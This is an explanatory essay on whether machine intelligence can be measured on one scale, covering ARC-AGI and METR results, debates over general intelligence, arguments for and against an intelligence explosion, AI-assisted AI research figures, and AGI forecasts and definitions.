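The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that benchmarks of this kind measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, a system that reaches a certain level of skill at a task earns

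generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

for that task, and its intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has already met, and priors are the knowledge it starts with. If one system needs 100 units of knowledge and practice to master a game and another needs 10,000 (invented numbers), the first earns a hundred times as much. An enormous table of ready-made answers would earn almost nothing. The measure doesn't avoid the problem of weights, however, because someone has to choose the range of tasks and decide how much each is worth.

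Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test this idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects hold together.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, gave critics an example of uneven ability. In May 2025 the best models solved about 3% of its puzzles, while the people who tried them solved about 60% on average. One of those models, OpenAI's o3, scored about 83% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Well-educated people from other fields had scored about 34% on a broader set of such questions, even with access to the web. Whether o3 was more intelligent than an average person therefore depended on how much weight each test was given, as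 with systems A and B. Factor analysis of AI models couldn't settle the question, because correlations among models don't determine where people belong on the scale.

That gap closed quickly, and by July 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was over 90%. The ARC Prize Foundation had already released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a set of small games without instructions, in which a player has to discover what the controls do and how to win, and loses marks for using more moves than people need. People can solve all the games. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, compared with about 69% on ARC-AGI-2. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a different harness that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the information in the model's context.

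These results count against reading the early scores as proof that such models could never handle unfamiliar puzzles. They are weaker evidence that the models are efficient in Chollet's sense, which counts both the moves a system makes during a game and how many similar games it may have practised on beforehand. An ARC-AGI-3 score reflects only the moves. The history also fits both sides of the argument about strange intelligence. Each new version of the test exposed a large weakness in models that were doing well elsewhere, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect, but developers have removed most of each weakness within about a year.

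### Succeeding half the time

A model can also be uneven within a single kind of work. In November 2025, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours and 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was only 27 minutes. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, though METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

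Some gap is inevitable, because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. If the model had been equally likely to fail in any minute of any task, it would have completed 93-minute tasks 80% of the time, since 0.5 raised to the power of 93/289 is 0.8. In fact, it achieved that success rate only on tasks less than a third as long. This suggests that the model failed some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length, as one would expect if its ability were uneven.

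How much an AI system's unreliability matters depends on the work. Someone who wants a mathematical proof and can check it automatically needs only one success in several attempts, while someone using the system to run a payroll needs it to be right nearly every time. The same model can therefore be excellent for one user and unusable for another.

### Is human intelligence general?

Most definitions of AGI use humans as the example of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is not general at all. They write that evolution prepared people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people overestimate their own range because they can't see which abilities they lack. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess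 player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with a program that is not especially hard to write.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean performing well in every computable environment, which nobody claims people can do. Hassabis argued that brains are general in a weaker sense, because with enough time, memory and data they could in principle learn anything computable.

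Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough time or memory, and this does make a large difference. A person could follow a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper, but if the program examined a million positions for one move and the person spent a minute on each, the move would take almost two years. An ordinary laptop with enough memory is also general in this sense, so this kind of generality isn't special to people. Hassabis has a better case if "general" means able to learn an unusually wide range of things in a reasonable time. People have learned to fly aircraft and prove theorems, neither of which their ancestors needed to survive.

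Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It says that any two methods of searching for the best option do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, as long as neither method tries the same option twice. Wolpert had already proved a similar result about learning from data. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that an intelligence able to do anything computable is not feasible.

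The theorem assumes that every possible problem counts equally. Suppose a system has seen ten zeros in a row and has to guess whether the next digit is 0 or 1. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven digits, only two begin with ten zeros, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all sequences are equally likely, the ten zeros are no help, and every method of guessing is right half the time. A world like that would have almost no patterns to learn, because fewer than one in a thousand long sequences of zeros and ones have a description more than 10 digits shorter than the sequence itself.

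The real world is full of patterns, and someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow does better than someone who doesn't. The theorem therefore allows one method to be better than another at all the problems anyone is likely to meet. It does show that every successful learner relies on assumptions about its world, and Leike and Hutter's examples show how badly an agent can do with the wrong ones. The theorem doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, who give simple environments more weight, and it doesn't favour specialists, who do no better than anyone else over all possible problems.

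Goldfeder and colleagues separately argue that a system that divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is true if the system divides the energy equally, but it could spend half on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument, that a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably be worse at each than a specialist. Training on one task can harm performance on another, but it can also help when the tasks have something in common. Google DeepMind's robots, for example, did better at unfamiliar jobs after learning from the web. A general system can also use specialist programs, such as one that predicts protein structures. Goldfeder and colleagues accept such combinations, so their view allows for a system that can do many kinds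 of tasks even if no single part of it can.

They want researchers to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to surpass people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure how fast a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's measure, but they object to his calling human intelligence general and using people as the benchmark. They don't say how to decide which tasks are useful, and without that decision two fast learners with different strengths would be as hard to rank as systems A and B.

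## Does the criticism undermine the case for an intelligence explosion?

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually treat intelligence as a quantity, and assume that a machine with more of it can build a machine with more still. If nobody can rank two machines with different strengths, it isn't clear what it would mean for machine intelligence to explode. But a weaker version of the argument requires only that machines keep getting better at AI research.

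### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the original argument, which has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
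4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century.

The first three steps don't require a single scale of intelligence, since a machine that is better than people at everything ranks above them whatever weight each task gets. But in the fourth step, the chain continues only if each machine is better than the last at designing machines, and people fall far behind in general only if the machines also improve at everything else. Both would follow if one growing quantity lay behind all these abilities, but otherwise each has to be argued for separately.

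The gains also mustn't shrink too fast. If the first redesign makes a machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines can keep improving forever without becoming more than about 21% better than the original.

In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) relied more openly on the linear model that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject, which places intelligence on a single scale. He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a small increase in cost, a baby Newton. People could educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

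### Three meanings of intelligence in Bostrom

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the best-known modern case for an explosion. One critic finds three conceptions of intelligence in it:

- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do
- a measurable amount of general mental effectiveness
- skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends

The critic argues that Bostrom needs a different meaning of "intelligence" for each part of his case. Rapid self-improvement requires intelligence to be an amount that can grow. The powers Bostrom expects a superintelligence to have, such as hacking, persuasion and scientific research, require a wide range of human abilities. A machine is most likely to pursue an absurd goal if its intelligence is only skill at finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon made a similar objection with two meanings instead of three.

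The critic argues that if intelligence is a mixture of abilities, there is no single variable to put into an equation for its growth through self-improvement. But such equations can have several variables, as the model of mutualism does. As an invented example, suppose an AI system has two skills, writing code and choosing experiments, and each rises every year by half the other's level. If they start at 1 and 2, they reach 2 and 2.5 after one year, 3.25 and 3.5 after two, and 5 and 5.1 after three. Both are soon growing by about 50% a year, although no single ability underlies both.

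The critic is right that this makes the argument harder to establish, because its proponents now have to show that the skills help one another and that no essential skill stays the same and holds back the rest.

### An argument that needs only one skill

The weaker version of Good's argument goes like this:

1. AI systems will become better than people at AI research.
2. They will use this skill to build systems that are better still at AI research.
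3. Each round of improvement will make the next one faster, at least for a while.
4. The resulting systems will also far surpass people at other things that matter.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) similarly define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

Many of the earlier criticisms hardly affect this version. Researchers can measure progress in AI research more directly, for example by how much computing it takes to train a model to a given standard, without deciding whether a machine is more intelligent than an octopus. The machine doesn't have to be an ideal Bayesian, have coherent preferences or choose good goals. Most of the work isn't physical either, though someone has to build the chips and power stations.

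Uneven ability is a more serious problem. AI research takes many skills, and a system that writes excellent code might be poor at noticing that a whole line of research is mistaken. The last step of Good's argument also needs more support than he gave it. A superb AI researcher wouldn't automatically be good at handling fragile objects, and might have to wait for data on touch that nobody has recorded yet.

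### Kelly's five objections

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made five objections to superhuman AI in an essay for the online magazine *Backchannel*:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.
2. People don't have general-purpose minds, and AI systems won't either.
3. Imitating human thinking in another material will cost too much.
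4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires.

Kelly's example of a specialized mind is a squirrel, which can remember where it hid thousands of acorns. He expects AI to produce many alien kinds of mind that surpass people in some ways, but none that surpasses them in every way, because any design involves trade-offs.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argues that all five objections could be true and machines could still outperform people. Every professional baseball outfielder runs, throws and hits better than the paper's author, and so is better at the job, just as Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother. But this doesn't show that any machine will be ahead of people in every dimension. The author expects machines to overtake people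 gradually, one dimension at a time.

Kelly's points about trade-offs and limits would be more worrying for believers in superintelligence if people were already close to the limit. He asks why we couldn't be, but gives no evidence that we are. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that many of our limits come from biology. For example, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a larger brain uses more energy. Machines have different limits. They also don't have to imitate human thinking, so the cost of imitating it may not matter.

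The fifth objection is harder to answer. Kelly calls the belief that more thinking is enough to solve major problems "thinkism". However clever physicists are, they need a collider to discover new particles, and biologists have to wait for cells to age. He adds that inventing better minds requires experiments, data, and trial and error. This point applies directly to the weaker version of Good's argument. AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, but large ones are expensive and can take months.

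### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who later designed the ARC puzzles, made a related argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He saw a mind as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture, so he thought improving the mind alone would achieve little. As evidence, he noted that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have proportionally exceptional power. Nobody builds AI alone, and he expected that no single AI could build one better than itself.

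In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that people are too similar to one another to show what is possible. The cleverest chimpanzees can't build rockets, but it would be wrong to infer that people can't. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played Go against itself for three days and surpassed what people had learned over centuries.

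AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. But Go has fixed rules, and every game ends with a clear result, so the program could generate as much reliable evidence as it needed. An AI researcher might have to wait weeks to find out whether an idea works, and a misleading test might make a bad idea look good.

Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Chollet used the No Free Lunch theorem against general intelligence. Yudkowsky's reply includes an example of how little generality can cost. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. A specialist that always predicts heads with a probability of 73% does best from the first toss. A more general method, Laplace's rule of succession, starts with no idea of the coin's bias. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next head a probability of

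(h + 1) / (n + 2)

After 73 heads in 100 tosses, the rule gives 74/102, or 72.5%, which is almost as good as the specialist's 73%. If another coin lands heads only 7 times in 100, the rule gives 7.8%, while the specialist still predicts 73%. Being general makes the rule less accurate than the specialist on the first coin, but the difference is very small after enough tosses. This also weakens Kelly's claim that a mind that can do everything must do nothing very well.

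Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about growth. Chollet claims that systems that improve themselves don't grow exponentially in practice, because they run into bottlenecks. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. That is a good counterexample to the general claim, but an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's view that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a single unified AI to have the same trouble.

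### One insight or thousands

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart wanted his team to use its inventions to make better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text to an astonished audience, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

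Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's inventions didn't feed back strongly enough into the work of inventing. A mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't improve the programmer's brain, whereas better AI could directly improve whatever is doing the research.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, gives some evidence about the size of the steps. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. That is an average gain of only 4.4% per improvement, which fits Hanson's view. But a company with thousands of AI researchers might find many small improvements without outside help. Even if it couldn't, AI progress could still accelerate across many companies.

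### Intelligence and power

A company with the best AI might still not control very much. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026), a podcast host, describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by that definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He considers such leaders competent and clever, but they aren't what people have in mind when they imagine superintelligence.

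Rationalists can answer that Yudkowsky's definition takes efficiency into account, so a president who orders a bridge to be built gets little credit for it. Legg and Hutter's measure also avoids the problem, because most of its environments don't give the agent an army.

But Stalin was a cobbler's son, born without an army. If we count only the resources he started with, he achieved something extremely improbable. Political skill was part of the reason, and rationalists include that in intelligence. Luck was another part, and nobody can separate the two by looking at one career. If chance alone picks one winner from 1,000 equally able revolutionaries, the winner still appears to have about 10 bits of optimization power.

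Patel's main point doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that training AI to write code doesn't provide much of either. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink them. One reader replied that thousands of copies of an AI could cooperate, and that each could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's. Even in Patel's scenario, people could lose most of their power if automated firms came to own most of the economy.

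*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, while our techne has grown enormously. A machine could likewise become much more intelligent before it had the factories and laboratories to make full use of its intelligence.

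### How much a bottleneck costs

Some simple arithmetic shows how much slow experiments could matter. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and programming and 20 days of waiting for experiments (these numbers are invented). If AI makes the thinking and programming instant, the project takes 20 days, so it is five times as fast. Even a much more intelligent AI can't make it any faster without shortening the experiments. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast,

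speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast instead of instant, the speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies the same reasoning to algorithms, following the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can become faster and the rest can't, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast.

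The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same experiments. If programming took no time, they might run smaller experiments or choose them more carefully. If that halved the wait, the project would be ten times as fast. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast might make progress only 50 times as fast. By the formula, that would mean only 2% of the work depends on something other than thought, much less than in the example.

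A fivefold speed-up would still be a huge change, since researchers could make five years of progress in one. But it would happen only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to remove one bottleneck after another, including shortages of chips and electricity.

### Rising and falling returns

Progress also depends on whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. Bostrom uses the equation

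rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Here, "optimization power" means the amount and quality of the effort to improve the system, not Yudkowsky's measure in bits. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of ability.

Suppose an AI system does all the research on itself. Its ability, A, starts at 1, and it supplies research effort at a rate of A/2 a year. If recalcitrance also starts at 1, these are the system's levels of ability in three cases (again with invented numbers):

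| Recalcitrance | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to √A | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.90 |
| Stays the same | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.03 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/√A | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 1,600 |

In the last case, A becomes infinite after four years, so the model must stop being realistic before then. After one year, though, the highest figure is only 14% above the lowest. Someone who measured the system's progress during that year might not be able to tell which case applied.

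Bostrom considers a case in which recalcitrance falls even faster, in proportion to 1/A. He suggests that this would roughly match the history of computing if steady effort had kept doubling the power of computers. Thorstad replies that the effort was not steady. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, rose eighteenfold. Returns have fallen in medicine too. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

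This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. The eighteenfold rise is in the effort per doubling, while Bostrom's equation uses the effort per extra unit. The effort per extra transistor fell enormously, because each doubling added twice as many transistors as the one before. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled research effort, effort would have grown much faster than difficulty, and progress would have accelerated. Progress didn't accelerate because people did most of the research, and doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the research it can do.

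Thorstad's argument that hardware isn't intelligence is therefore stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He adds that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields.

However, whether a gain is linear depends on the units. In chess, a 400-point rating lead means odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead about 100 to 1, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence that AI's ability was doubling at regular intervals. Since then, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has grown roughly exponentially, while their scores on Epoch AI's index have risen in more of a straight line. Without an agreed unit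 of intelligence, nobody can say which measure shows the true rate at which AI's intelligence is growing.

This is a problem for anyone who claims that intelligence itself will grow exponentially, but it is less of a problem for the argument about AI research. Defenders of that argument can use a more practical unit, such as the number of human researchers needed to match the AI's contribution.

Thorstad's objections don't depend on the rationalist idea of intelligence being too narrow. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He still thinks that rapid and sustained growth in machine intelligence is improbable, and that neither Bostrom nor Chalmers has given enough evidence for it. In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky also treated the returns from reinvesting intelligence as an open problem. His evidence for rising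 returns includes our ancestors' brains, which kept evolving to be larger despite the drawbacks. This suggests that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, but it is only indirect evidence about the returns from AI research.

### AI doing AI research

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the share was below 5% before Anthropic previewed its programming tool, Claude Code. A chart in the same piece shows that code output per person had reached eight times its earlier level. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. All these figures are self-reported,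 and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings behind the 26% figure.

Anthropic has nevertheless reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is compatible with the other figures. If writing code takes 40% of researchers' time (an invented figure) and becomes eight times as fast, their work as a whole becomes about 1.5 times as fast (1 / (0.6 + 0.05)). Some of the extra code may also have little value.

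OpenAI published a chart of its researchers' spending on AI, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that the steep rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This figure is self-reported too, and it measures how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries.

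METR has used the NanoGPT speedrun to compare AI with human researchers. It estimated that people need about 16 hours to make the training 1% faster, costing about $2,500, though it calls this figure very uncertain. People spend much of that time on ideas that fail. METR then had six AI models try to improve a March 2026 version that people had already optimized heavily. The budget was up to $10,000, which would pay for a gain of about 4% from people. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

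*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. To use invented numbers, suppose a person would need 100 hours to pick 100 apples, and the robot picks 70 low ones that would have taken the person 20 of those hours. The robot picks 70% of the apples, but the person still has to work for 80 hours, so the harvest is only 1.25 times as fast. Similarly, the share of research that an AI system leads can overstate how much the system speeds up research if it gets the easier projects.

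Tom Cunningham and eight other economists concluded in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the feedback loops between AI and AI research are not currently strong enough for an explosion. Two of them explain in a note published by METR (2026) that they want to know whether the rapid progress of the past five years is likely to accelerate. The feedback could become stronger as AI takes on harder projects, so we can't infer from their conclusion how long it will remain too weak.

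Rapid progress alone isn't evidence of an explosion, because the resources for AI research are also growing fast. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. AI could therefore improve quickly even if people did all the research. The evidence would be stronger if progress kept accelerating while computing power and the number of human researchers grew no faster than before.

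## Do AGI forecasts depend on which idea of intelligence is used?

AGI forecasters predict when a machine will pass certain tests or do certain jobs. They seldom use the definitions of intelligence that philosophers and AI researchers argue about, but the choice of tests and jobs can still change a forecast by decades.

### Five different machines

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part, has run two questions on AGI since 2020. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, is about a single system that can pass four tests. An early version on Metaculus describes them like this:

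1. Chat well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, a prize for programs that judges mistake for a person.
2. Score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
3. Do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.
4. Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

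GPT-6 Astra has solved problems that professional mathematicians could not solve, but it could fail the third test only because its developers trained it on too many old exams.

The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to hold a two-hour conversation in which judges can send pictures and sound, according to a copy on the prediction market Manifold. The system must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and, with a suitable robot, assemble a model car.

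In late October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. The median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months, which would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the general system. That date is rough because it comes from adding medians, and only 357people answered the question about superintelligence. But it makes some sense for superintelligence to come first if the model car is the hardest part of the general system's test.

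*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) excludes physical tasks from its definition of AGI but sets a much higher standard. It surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of prediction. In every mainly non-physical occupation, an AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost at most five times as much as human labour. A footnote instead compares AI with the best human performance. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

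People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Half of 80% is 40%, so a typical expert would give AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047. This definition includes physical work, so it seems harder to meet than the Institute's, yet the 50% date was three years earlier.

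The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, a system that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. In the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, a similar system appears in March 2027. Someone could consistently expect an automated coder within two years and the Institute's AGI in 2050.

### The question or the forecaster

Metaculus's medians have moved a lot while the questions stayed the same:

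| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | October 2026 | April 2030 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast date for the general system moved three years later during 2025, then nearly two years earlier between July and October 2026. New evidence may explain much of this, but some of it may be due to the several hundred people who joined the question over the period. The changes are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty, since the middle half of the latest forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

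The same people give very different forecasts depending on how the AI capability is defined. The Institute also asked its panel when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. For AGI, the medians were 2050 and 2047. Each group's two forecasts were therefore about twenty years apart, while the groups differed from each other by only two or three years on either question. The public's median for the eight-hour tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'.

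Groups can have similar median forecasts even when their members disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasts also depend on wording, even when the meaning barely changes. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers it surveyed when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. The combined forecast for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, although the dates should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks. A gap that large suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when either would happen.

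People who agree that AGI means matching humans at most tasks can still disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out. The research company Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) that Astra meets the definition of "competent AGI" that the company had published 13 months earlier. Competent AGI is the first of Forrester's four stages and is evidently far below the Institute's standard.

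### Ten abilities instead of one

Some researchers have tried to include the variety of human abilities in the definition itself. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis of mental tests. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points:

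| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, which includes tasks such as summarizing the end of a story the user showed it the day before. The ten separate scores are more informative than the total, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting all ten, warning that a system could score 90% overall and still have amnesia.

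Adding up the scores brings back the problem of weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accept that other weights would be reasonable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, for example, would give GPT-5 zero because of its memory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensing and moving, so a system with perfect scores for thinking and zero for sensing and moving would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues would also deduct points from a system that can't see or hear, but not for lacking a body.

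The definition deliberately leaves out physical skills, because it is meant to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities that were dropped from an earlier list of 16. People who think that intelligence depends on a body would object. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also excludes acting autonomously, and that it measures breadth by the number of areas covered, not by how well a system copes with new conditions. Like g, its list of abilities comes from differences between people, so it can leave out an ability that every adult has and machines lack.

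Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the definition can't yet show how close the latest systems are to AGI.

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, and doesn't combine them into a total score. The team included Shane Legg, who with Hutter had defined a single score for every possible agent. They propose giving the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people a system beats at each faculty. A system above the human median at all ten would outrank a person who was average at everything, however the faculties were weighted, but the result would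 still depend on which faculties and tests were chosen.

Burnell and colleagues show profiles of three hypothetical systems because good tests for several faculties don't exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for people who design such tests.

The two frameworks also differ on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think a model's reliance on searching documents hides a weakness in its memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A model with good built-in document search might therefore fail a memory test under the first framework and pass it under the second.

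### Measuring tasks by length

METR's time horizons seem to avoid these disputes, because nobody has to define intelligence to time a person at work. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(ln H − ln t))

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, H is the model's time horizon at 50% success, β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve, as in Epoch AI's index. METR put H at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

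Like Claude Opus 4.5, Mythos has a shorter horizon when it has to be more reliable. At 80% success, its horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If H is 16 hours, the curve implies that Mythos would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 4 minutes or less, though this is an extrapolation that a few faulty tasks could distort.

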